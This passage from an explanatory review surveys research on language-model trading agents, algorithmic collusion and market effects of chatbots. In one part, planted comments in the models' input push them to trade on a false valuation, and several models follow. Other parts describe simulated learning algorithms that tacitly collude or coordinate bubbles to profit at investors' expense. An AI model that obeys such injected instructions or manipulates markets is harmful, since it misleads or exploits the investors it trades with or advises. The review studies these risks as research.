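*Dissecting AI Trading* reports markets with a fundamental value of 14, as in Henning and colleagues, but with 20 periods and fourteen models. On average across the models, the price rose above 14 early on and later came back down, but results varied widely by model. The price stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3, while it was off by about 11 units with Llama 3.1 70B and by only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B.

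Two models appear in both studies, and their results suggest that the model alone does not predict how calm a market will be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was 0.7 units in the first study and 4.3 in the second, and GPT-4o's was 0.9 and 5.3. One would expect smaller errors in the second study, because its instructions stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times and told the model to act as a rational participant. The studies also differed in how much price history they gave the models and how long they ran, and chance may have played a part.

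The agents in the second study showed two habits also found in human investors. They extrapolated from recent price changes, expecting a return over the next ten periods that was 4 to 6 percentage points higher if the price had risen 10 per cent in the latest period. They also showed the disposition effect, and were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price.

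The second finding is less secure. The researchers set the purchase price of the initial shares at 14, so for an agent that had not yet bought anything, a gain meant that the share was overpriced and selling it was the right decision. They accounted for the agents' own price forecasts, which makes the result harder to dismiss, but not for the gap between price and value.

Next, the researchers gave all the agents in a market a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of twenty habits of thought. Without such a prompt, the reported figure, apparently the average price, was 16.96. It rose to 22.3 when the prompt encouraged momentum trading (buying because the price is rising) and to 22.5 when it encouraged the belief that a new era had made old valuations obsolete. Discouraging these habits lowered it to 15.4 and 14.9, respectively. Among the prompts meant to calm the market, the one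 that discouraged extrapolation lowered it most, to 14.7.

Many of the other prompts had no clear effect. Encouraging loss aversion, which most textbooks treat as a bias, reduced the figure to 14.1, closer to the true value than any attempt to remove a bias. That makes sense if agents who fear losses won't pay more than 14, but it also shows how hard it is to predict an instruction's effect. The researchers suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading systems. Instructions can also push the other way. When the wealth platform in Baldinger's study rewrote its chatbot's instructions, its customers' purchases shifted.

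### What models learn from prices

A model that avoids bubbles when it knows the dividends may still fail when it can learn what other traders know only from the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests this in prediction markets, where a security pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 otherwise. Three models took turns trading with a computer that accepted every trade and then adjusted the price. Under the computer's pricing rule, a trader who cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. The three models' combined information was always enough to determine the answer.

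In the easiest version, each trader receives one yes-or-no signal, and the security pays if at least two of the three signals are yes. The first trader's signal is yes, so it calculates a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the other two is also yes and moves the price to 0.75. The second trader, whose signal is also yes, infers the first signal from this price and moves the price to 1.

In the hardest version, each trader knows the other two signals but not its own, and the security pays only if exactly two are yes. In fact all three are, so the security is worthless. The correct reasoning runs as follows:

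- The first trader sees two yeses and can't tell whether its own signal is a third, so it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0. Everyone now knows that the second or the third signal, or both, must be a yes.
- The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been a no, the second trader would have known that its own was a yes and would have moved the price to 1. The third signal must therefore be a yes.
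- The third trader sees two yeses, knows that its own signal is another, and moves the price to 0.

The decisive clue is that the price did not move. Economists call this problem the dirty faces puzzle. Every model could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it directly, but none seemed to recognise it while trading.

| Version | The security pays if | Actual signals | Median probability given to the right answer |
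|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | All yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Third is no | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | All yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 0.50 |

These medians come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. A probability of 0.50 is no better than a coin toss. In about one in five of the very hard markets, the final price put near certainty on the wrong answer. Accuracy did not clearly change when the models could post public messages, trade for longer or see a summary of what had worked in earlier markets. More capable teams did better on average, mainly because they had fewer disastrous markets.

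In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the answer more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions. In the hardest, they failed about as often, but they tended to leave the price near 0.5 instead of pushing it confidently to the wrong end. This is an improvement for someone taking advice, because an advisor that reports its uncertainty does less damage than one that is sure and wrong. Most people also manage only about two steps of this kind of reasoning, so the models do not compare badly with human traders.

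### When every model reads the same news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades explained by the gap and measured how similar the remainders were across models. A pair's average test score predicted this similarity, but sharing a provider did not. They estimate that however many such models' trades are averaged, about half the variance of a single model's remainder is left. Correlated errors therefore limit a market's accuracy, as in the arithmetic for shared advice.

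The evidence that more capable models agree more with each other is suggestive but thin. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. A weak model's answers may also contain more random noise, which by itself makes them match other models' answers less closely. The remaining agreement is not all shared error, since two good models may have good reasons to treat an analyst's opinion the same way. The pattern fits the forecasting markets, where the strongest models from two companies all settled at or near 60 and the weaker ones differed widely. If the pattern holds, an investor who consults a second chatbot from another company gets a less independent opinion than it seems.

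The researchers then simulated a market in which the share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As they gradually replaced random traders with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini 2.0 model, the price followed the value more closely. When a single model made up the whole market, the pricing error was largest with Sonnet, the most capable of the three (2.1 units, compared with 1.3 for Gemini), because it traded more cautiously. The task was easy, since each model received a slightly noisy estimate of the share's value and only had to act on it.

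In a further version, every model also read eight comments per round, all claiming that this estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the estimate is 120 and the price is 100, a model that accepts the comments will value the share at 92 to 96 and sell when it should buy. With only language models in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the share's value under neutral comments, but only 54 per cent of Haiku's orders and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so under the misleading ones.

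The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether models follow instructions planted in their input. This is still a realistic weakness for advisors that search the web before answering. If thousands of investors ask different chatbots about a share on the day a false report spreads, all the answers may draw on that report.

### From models that trade to people who take advice

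The calm results of 2025 and the bubbles of 2026 are compatible, because results varied with the models used, how they were mixed and the instructions they were given. Henning and colleagues and *Machine Spirits* both found large differences between models. Three of the six models in the first study traded somewhat like people in a bubble, and five of the 15 in the second formed bubbles, though far larger ones. One of Henning's three mixed markets also had a bubble. A study with one model, one prompt and three runs could find either calm trading or a large bubble, so we can't conclude from a single result whether language models stabilise markets.

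The calm results would carry over to advised people only if the advisor kept forecasting 60 when the market price was far from it. The experiments suggest that it may not. In an overpriced market, a forecast of 60 looks wrong until enough people follow it, as in the earlier example of participants who switch from 80 to 60. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini gave up that forecast among trend-followers, and people in the 2005 and 2008 markets were largely trend-followers. A chatbot that adapts to the traders around it could reinforce its users' boom even though it prices the asset perfectly in a market of its own copies.

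The unstable results would carry over to people with AI advisors only if they acted on the advice about as readily as the models act on their own forecasts. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, agents that expected a higher price promptly bought more, whereas in surveys, human investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their expectations. People also forget, hesitate and ask someone else, and Baldinger's investors did not act on most of the assistant's buy recommendations. This inertia would dampen a boom started by bad advice, but it would also dampen the effect of good advice during a boom that people had started themselves.

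A model may also forecast differently when it advises an investor than when it trades. In these markets, the experimenters instructed it to maximise its own earnings and gave it a tidy table of past prices. Investors often include an opinion in their questions, and Damm and colleagues found that the answer depends on how the investor asks.

None of these experiments put people and language models in the same market, and *Dissecting AI Trading* says that their interaction could produce qualitatively different dynamics. The newest models tested date from early 2026. A test of people advised by a model would have to let the model see the prices that its advice helped to produce, because Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini deviated from the correct value only in response to market prices.

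## Algorithms that manipulate prices or collude

A trader can profit from a price it has moved itself, provided that other traders react. Suppose a share trades at 50, and each purchase raises the price by 1 while each sale lowers it by 1. A program that buys ten shares pays 51 for the first and 60 for the last, 555 in all. If it then sells them and nobody else has traded, it receives between 59 and 50 per share, 545 in all, and loses 10. But if the rise attracts buyers who push the price up by another 5 before the program sells, it receives 595 and gains 40. If these followers add f to the price, the program's profit is

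10 × (f − 1).

In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trading program pushes a share's price away from its value whether or not other traders follow, so it can distort the market and still lose money.

Other programs profit from orders that people have already sent, so they don't need other traders to follow them. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Berger and co-authors (2020) with a program that could act before each incoming order took effect. If shares were on offer at 100 and 101 and someone sent an order to buy at the best price, the program bought the share at 100 and resold it to that person for 100.9. Trading volume and the number of standing bids were higher than in markets with only human traders, even though the program made these buyers pay more.

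### A bot that pumped the price

Veiga and Vorsatz tested pump and dump in two experiments, which Bao and colleagues summarise. In the 2009 experiment, a share paid either a high or a low amount with equal probability, and four of the twelve participants knew which. A trading bot waited 25 seconds, then bought 10 of the 24 shares by repeatedly bidding slightly more than the best bid. It then sold them by undercutting the best offer, and stopped 50 seconds before the close. Participants knew a program was present but not what it would do.

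The bot distorted prices when the share's true value was low, but not when it was high. It usually lost money, as one might expect of a program that followed a fixed sequence of trades and was not instructed to seek a profit.

There are two plausible reasons why the direction mattered. First, the bot's purchases raised the price, which was correct only when the share was valuable. When it was worthless, the eight uninformed participants could not tell the bot's purchases from those of someone who knew good news. Second, the four informed participants could correct a price that was too low by buying with cash, but they could correct one that was too high only by selling shares they already owned. If the shares were spread evenly at the start, these four held eight between them, fewer than the bot bought.

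Bao and colleagues do not settle whether the bot distorts prices because short selling is banned or because uninformed traders mistake it for an insider. Testing a bot that sells first and buys back later would help. If the ban is the cause, this bot should do little harm, because informed traders could buy the underpriced shares. If the traders' mistake is the cause, it should lower the price of valuable shares as much as the original bot raised the price of worthless ones.

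In the 2010 experiment, the share had three possible values. The bot had a lasting effect only in the version where four participants knew the exact value, and again only when that value was low. In the other versions, participants knew at most that one value was impossible. This supports the idea that participants mistook the bot for an informed trader, because copying a run of purchases makes most sense when some traders know the share's value. The bot earned a profit on average this time. Bao and colleagues see the two experiments as an argument for requiring insiders to disclose their trades.

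People can also correct for manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some participants to distort prices, but prices remained as accurate as they were without manipulators because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Traders do not always correct for manipulation successfully, however. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011) also paid participants to manipulate prices and found that prices became less accurate. Traders also need some idea of which way the manipulator is pushing prices, which Veiga and Vorsatz's participants lacked. Warning people about manipulation can itself unsettle a market, as the announcement of a possible spoofer did.

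### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Algorithms trading in the same market may also learn to avoid competing with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found this in computer simulations with no human participants.

In their simulated market, a few trading algorithms learn the exact value of a new asset each period and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, whatever the news. They represent investors such as amateurs who trade on price charts and funds that hedge a risk. A market maker sees the combined orders of the algorithms and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

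A simplified version with two algorithms shows why they would gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is worth 10 more than usual and each unit bought raises its price by 1. (In the full model, the market maker adjusts this sensitivity.)

| | Units bought by each | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| Both hold back | 2.50 and 2.50 | 5.00 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
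| Only one holds back | 3.75 and 2.50 | 6.25 | 14.1 and 9.4 |

Both algorithms earn more if both hold back, but then either could earn still more by trading harder at the other's expense. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if it has these two features. The last column shows why such restraint should be hard to sustain. The middle column shows that the price reflects two thirds of the news when the algorithms compete, but only half when they hold back.

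The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly repeats those that paid off. Each one keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. After each trade, the algorithm updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

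The forgetting rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ is the weight on future profits. If α is 0.1, an old score of 100 and a new result of 50 give a new score of 95. The algorithm often picks actions at random early on, but over time it almost always takes the action with the highest score.

### Punishment triggered by prices

When noise trading is light and information-insensitive investors are numerous, the algorithms learn to punish each other. Dou and colleagues explain how this develops:

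1. While their rivals still act at random, algorithms earn most by trading hard, so hard trading gets the highest scores.
2. As random choices become rare, all the algorithms trade hard against each other. Prices follow the news closely, profits fall, and so do the scores for trading hard.
3. Occasional random choices reveal that cautious trading pays better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. The algorithms begin to trade cautiously in that situation, which keeps price movements moderate and brings the same situation back.
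4. After a large price movement, trading hard still has the highest score, so all of them do it.

An algorithm that deviates from mutual restraint therefore causes a large price movement, and the others respond by competing. In the example above, deviating earns an extra 1.6 once, while each period of competition lowers the algorithm's profit by 1.4 compared with mutual restraint. Two periods of competition are enough to make deviating unprofitable, unless the algorithm gives future profits little weight.

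Because the algorithms can't see each other's orders, this only works if they can infer from prices what the others did. In the example, an algorithm that breaks ranks raises the price by 1.25 more than one that holds back. The others can detect this if random orders typically move the price by 0.1, but not if they move it by 5. Dou and colleagues also prove that rational traders cannot sustain such a scheme if there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to hide their information even without colluding, and prices reveal too little about who has broken ranks.

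### Bad luck that teaches caution

With heavy noise trading, the algorithms still earn more than they would under competition, because bad luck leads them to stop trading aggressively, not because they punish each other.

Suppose trading hard earns 14 on average and holding back earns 12.5. If random orders move the price against an algorithm several times while it trades hard, its score for that action may fall to 10. It then holds back, and because it updates only the score of the action it takes, the score for trading hard stays at 10. Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the score rises to 18, the algorithm keeps trading hard, and later results pull the score back towards 14. A later run of bad luck can still make it switch to holding back.

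This process discourages large orders more than small ones, because doubling an order also doubles the potential loss from a random price movement. Dou and colleagues call the effect over-pruning. All the algorithms end up trading too cautiously, and each benefits from the others' caution.

Less noise strengthens collusion through punishment but weakens collusion through over-pruning, since algorithms that over-prune then have less bad luck to learn from. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that profits were above the competitive level when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. The algorithms take their extra profits mainly from information-insensitive investors under punishment and from noise traders under over-pruning.

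In both cases prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid, so a given order moves the price more. In the theoretical model, adding informed traders reduces the damage.

### How far the collusion result carries

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and the algorithms have none. The objection is strongest for over-pruning, where the algorithms merely share a flaw and don't threaten one another. It is weaker for price triggers, which reward restraint and penalize deviation much as a human cartel would. Other traders face the same worse prices whatever the behavior is called, but the name matters to competition authorities, who usually look for evidence of communication or intent and would find neither here.

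A bigger question is whether the result would hold outside the simulation. Goldstein argues that it should, because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, don't behave differently when researchers observe them. But this argument covers only the algorithms, not the other simulated traders. The noise traders never stop trading and the information-insensitive investors never change their rule, however much they lose, whereas people might. In Corgnet and colleagues' market, human traders learned to protect themselves from a fast algorithm within twenty rounds.

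The algorithms were also very simple, and all of them used the same method with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They argue that trading firms could become similar by building on the same AI models. In an extension where each algorithm chose its own forgetting rate, the group sometimes settled on the less accurate learning method, although any one algorithm could have earned more by switching to the more accurate method alone.

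Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated more capable algorithms and found a different problem. Their algorithms were neural networks, which can choose any portfolio instead of picking from a short list of actions. Each algorithm divided its money between one share and a safe asset, in a market based on data for ten US shares. The researchers compared the results with those of ideal traders who already knew how the market sets prices.

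The algorithms made prices more efficient and the market more liquid, but less so than ideal traders would have. The gap widened as more algorithms joined or as they controlled more money. Each algorithm had to learn by trying out trades, which moved prices at random and distorted the results the others learned from. When competition increased, the algorithms expanded their positions too much rather than becoming too cautious.

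This does not refute price-triggered collusion, because Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented it by hiding anything that depended on past trades. But over-pruning needs no memory of earlier prices, and it predicts that algorithms will trade too little, not too much. The two markets differ in many ways, including whether the algorithms have private information, but the contrast suggests that over-pruning depends on the learning method and could disappear as firms adopt better methods.

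### Algorithms that plan a bubble

Better algorithms may also make manipulation easier. The Q-learning algorithms above only react to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave simulated traders a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will affect later prices and profits. They also added to the market positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error.

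Goldstein describes how, when good news arrives, the planning algorithms buy together and push the price beyond what the news justifies. Positive-feedback investors follow, and the algorithms sell to them as the price returns to the asset's value. The scheme also works in reverse, producing a slump instead of a bubble. Algorithms without a planning module did not produce this pattern.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than trading cautiously together. Once the bubble is large, each algorithm gains by selling before the others. And if one deviates early, a large bubble may never form, which weakens the others' punishment. According to the paper, the algorithms overcame both obstacles with more elaborate price triggers, without communicating. They settled on creating bubbles when positive-feedback trading was strong, and prices became more volatile. Goldstein described the research as work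 in progress.

None of the traders in these simulations were people or took advice. But a popular advisor that follows trends would turn its clients into positive-feedback investors. In the example at the start of this section, pump and dump loses money if followers add less than 1 to the price. If people acting alone would add 0.5, the program loses 5. If shared advice to buy rising shares increases their reaction to 2, the program gains 10. The advisor can be honest, unlike a chatbot whose owner tells it to promote a product.

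Investors who share an advisor would also be easier to predict. A manipulator can't ask thousands of investors how they will react to a price rise, but it can ask the chatbot that advises them. Professionals who might trade against the bubble could do the same.

Advice that discouraged trend chasing, which some robo-advisors seem to give, would have the opposite effect. With fewer followers to sell to, the manipulator would be left with the 10-unit loss from moving the price up and down by itself. In 2026 Goldstein reported early theoretical work suggesting that human traders could keep an advantage over algorithms in many cases, because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

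## Prices in real markets after the arrival of algorithms and chatbots

In their simulations, Dou and colleagues knew what each asset was worth and could calculate how much of the news the price did not reflect. Nobody knows an asset's true value on a real exchange, so economists measure the bid-ask spread, price impact (how far a trade moves the price), volatility, and whether past price changes predict later ones. When they call a market efficient, they usually mean that prices reflect news quickly and are hard to predict. Prices can meet this standard and still be far from the asset's value.

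Economists also need a way to establish causes, because trading firms choose where to use their algorithms and investors probably ask chatbots more questions when a company is in the news. They look for events that changed the use of a technology for an unrelated reason, such as an exchange upgrade that reached some shares before others, the closure of a trading floor, a chatbot outage or a national ban. For example, the average spread might fall from 10 to 7 cents on upgraded shares and from 10 to 9 cents on shares still waiting. The upgrade then accounts for 2 cents of the 3-cent fall, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

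### Narrower spreads and quicker prices

Until 2003, dealers known as specialists published the best buying and selling prices on the New York Stock Exchange by hand. That year the exchange replaced this with software that published a new quote whenever the orders changed. Trading programs got quicker feedback and sent the exchange more messages. The exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could separate the effect of algorithms from other changes that year in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. Adverse selection also declined, meaning that traders who posted prices lost less to better-informed traders who accepted them.

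Hendershott and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2011, and it became the standard evidence that algorithms help markets. But it covers a few fairly calm months, and they left open whether algorithms help as much in turbulent or falling markets. The new software also made published quotes more up to date, which could have changed the measured spread even if no algorithm had reacted.

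*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) examined 120 US stocks in 2008 and 2009, using Nasdaq data that identified trades by 26 high-frequency firms. These firms' programs trade very quickly and hold shares only briefly. The study split price movements into a lasting part and a temporary part that soon reversed. The firms traded in the direction of the lasting part and against the temporary part, even on the most volatile days. They did this by accepting other traders' offers, while prices tended to move against their own standing offers. Their trades predicted prices only seconds ahead, so they helped prices reach their next level slightly sooner, but the study can't show whether that level was right.

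The international evidence is similar, except on volatility. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* (Boehmer, Fong and Wu, 2021) estimates the effects of algorithmic trading in 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011, using the dates when exchanges began to let trading firms place their computers next to the exchange's own. Algorithmic trading made markets more liquid and prices more efficient, and it lowered institutional investors' trading costs, but it also increased short-term volatility.

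The pandemic allowed researchers to study the reverse change, because the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 and went fully electronic. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2023) found that spreads, volatility and pricing errors rose as a result, especially around the opening and closing auctions. US share prices also reached their pandemic low that day, so the result depends on the crisis having affected NYSE shares and the comparison shares in the same way. If it did, human traders on the floor were still contributing something that the algorithms did not replace.

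### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. In a joint report that year, the US futures and securities regulators traced the start of the crash to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

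This rule created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. High-frequency programs bought many of these contracts, but they keep only small positions and soon resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

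*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They did not start the crash, but their usual trading gave the market little support against such a large seller. Average spreads over several calm months, like those measured in 2003, do not show the risk of such an event.

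### ChatGPT outages

Cheng, Lin and Zhao were among the first to use ChatGPT outages to measure how chatbots affect share prices. Their paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025), covers eight outages between February and August 2023 that lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume in US shares fell by about 10 per cent of its average level according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, or about 6 per cent according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Both articles draw on interviews with the paper's co-authors. Volume began to fall about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors probably used ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news and among institutional investors. Price impact and the variance of returns also fell.

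*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) extends the design to 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and focuses on retail investors (private individuals). It compares 2,340 shares in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same shares at the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Price impact | −15% |
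| Effective spread (what traders actually paid) | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

The last row is the least reliable. Market-wide volatility is the same for every share, so the 2,340 shares add no information about it, and the estimate is based on only 21 outages. A few unusually quiet days could account for much of the difference. It also seems unlikely that a 6 per cent drop in retail trading could remove more than a quarter of the market's common movements.

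Outages also show only the influence of people who need the chatbot at that moment. *AIDA* (2026) is a record of AI service failures that its researchers compared with trading on two blockchains, the shared ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrencies. On one of them, traders launched new programs at about 76 per cent of the normal rate during OpenAI outages, but programs already running traded as usual. So a strategy someone wrote with ChatGPT's help in January can still affect prices during an outage in March.

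### Better information or shared overreaction

Both ChatGPT studies found that price impact and volatility fell during outages, but they explain this in opposite ways. Cheng, Lin and Zhao think that ChatGPT helps investors trade on real information. Suppose a share of all orders, q, comes from traders who know that the asset is worth d more or less than its current price. A market maker who posts prices at a distance s from that price earns s on every other order and loses d − s on the informed ones, so it breaks even when

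(1 − q) × s = q × (d − s), which gives s = q × d.

If 5 per cent of orders are informed and d is $1, the market maker must charge 5 cents on each side. If an outage lowers the informed share to 4 per cent, 4 cents is enough. On this account, a calmer market with narrower spreads suggests that prices are absorbing less news. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative in the long run.

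Xiaoxue He thinks that ChatGPT makes small investors' mistakes more alike, which raises volatility and leads market makers to charge more. The other explanation is that these investors trade on real information. In that case the price should stay where they moved it, whereas it should come back if they are overreacting.

Heavy retail selling was followed by lower prices over the next 5 to 15 minutes and higher prices after three to five days. This reversal mostly disappeared during ChatGPT outages, which supports the overreaction account, but the estimates for the later days are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence on purchases, however, suggests that ChatGPT improved investors' buying decisions. When they bought heavily during an outage, returns over the next three days were significantly lower than after similar buying with ChatGPT available.

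Other studies support parts of both accounts. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted annual returns 2 to 4 percentage points higher than non-adopters. The funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the gap between better- and worse-informed investors. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) links chatbot use to more informed trading and lower liquidity.

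Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which chatbots first make prices more efficient, because investors are better informed, and later make them less efficient, because more investors make the same errors. In US data, the gains in efficiency peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, or around October 2023. The eight outages that Cheng, Lin and Zhao used all fall before that date, while Xiaoxue He's sample runs to the end of 2024. Splitting the 21 outages at the peak would test this explanation, though each group would be small.

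Chatbots could also make prices more informative for some people and less so for others. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, compares an investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders with one whose AI model spots a pattern in published reports. Both may trade profitably, but only the first adds a new fact to the market. If the model can already predict good sales from the reports, the visit changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on private knowledge. In Shimao's simulated market, as advanced AI spread, the information that prices revealed beyond the best public analysis fell by 13 per cent, while the information they gave to people with simpler tools rose by 36 per cent.

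Shimao also gave two OpenAI models the same private estimate of a company's earnings in 50 cases. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6 per cent less than GPT-5.2 when both also had the share's past returns. The test involved no investors, but it suggests that a better advisor may lead its clients to rely less on their own knowledge.

### How variance ratios mislead

The evidence for the October 2023 peak depends partly on variance ratios, which rose during ChatGPT outages. The ratio compares price changes over a long interval with those over a short one. For two periods it is

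variance of the two-period change / (2 × variance of the one-period change).

The ratio is 1 if successive price changes are unrelated. It is higher if prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, as when they absorb news slowly, and lower if they tend to reverse. A rise in the ratio during outages therefore suggests that prices absorb news more slowly then.

Narrower spreads can also raise the variance ratio. Suppose a share's value changes each period with a variance of 0.03, and each trade takes place at random 0.10 above or below that value, depending on whether a buyer or a seller accepts the posted price. This adds 0.02 to the variance of the price change over any interval. The one-period variance is then 0.05 and the two-period variance is 0.08, so the ratio is 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.80. If the distance shrinks to 0.05, it adds only 0.005 and the ratio rises to 0.065 / 0.07, or 0.93,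 even though news reaches the price at the same speed. Since spreads narrowed during the outages Xiaoxue He studied, this could explain part of the rise in variance ratios, unless the researcher calculated them from the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer.

The test also misses large, steady pricing errors. A share that always trades $50 above its value has the same price changes, and so the same variance ratio, as one that trades at its value. An improved variance ratio on a real exchange is therefore weak evidence that a bubble has shrunk, as Asparouhova and colleagues' laboratory markets also suggest.

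### Italy's ban

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March until 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared shares of Italian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, and analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who followed the same Italian companies.

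Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. Trading in Italian shares declined and spreads widened, but both effects were smaller for companies with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT. Prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which the researchers take as a sign that prices had reflected less of the news beforehand. However, a one-standard-deviation earnings surprise moved Italian prices by only an extra 0.05 percentage points over three days. In the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu and colleagues also report that forecasts became less accurate, and that the effects on analysts were stronger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text.

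Besides removing a research tool, the ban reduced the value of the Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with most by about 9 per cent compared with less exposed ones, and that shock could have widened spreads by itself. People could also evade the ban by connecting through another country, so the estimates may understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

Spreads widened when Italy lost ChatGPT for a month but narrowed when US investors lost it for a few hours. Both results could be correct because the outages differed in length. In a short outage, market makers benefit from facing fewer well-informed traders. Over a month, analysts write less and everyone knows less about each company, which makes posting prices riskier. The companies also differed, as Xiaoxue He's US sample consists of shares that small investors trade heavily.

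### Whether investors trade more alike

Xiaoxue He found no significant change in the imbalance between retail purchases and sales in each interval when ChatGPT was down. However, the imbalance varied more from one interval to the next during outages, and share prices moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common factor explained 20.8 per cent of price movements in normal periods and 14.1 per cent during outages. But this percentage also falls whenever the whole market is calm, so the finding has the same weakness as the one on market-wide volatility.

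Two studies compared the market before and after ChatGPT's launch. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh that scored companies by how much useful detail an AI system could extract from their filings. After the launch, companies with high scores had less informed trading, lower trading costs and more one-sided orders, particularly from retail investors. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* reports that Stanco and Chung (2025) found higher volume, lower volatility and better efficiency after the launch for companies with a lot of available information. The lower volatility conflicts with the outage studies, which found higher volatility when ChatGPT was available. Interest rates and investors' enthusiasm for technology shares also changed around the launch, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully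 separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

Investors who use different chatbots may receive conflicting advice. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, asked models from six providers how thousands of news headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. When the cinema company AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day's price and those from OpenAI and Google rated it bad. A stock's trading volume the next day was 4.6 per cent higher when disagreement between the models was one standard deviation greater. Retail investors bought and sold more, and their net buying changed little. Share prices of large companies also reacted more slowly to earnings news when the models disagreed.

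The models' disagreement about a headline also predicted lower returns later. This link was 67 per cent weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were acting on the models' answers. The disagreement may still partly reflect ambiguous news, which would divide people even without chatbots. Models can favour similar shares, as the earlier finding showed, and still disagree about how to interpret a headline.

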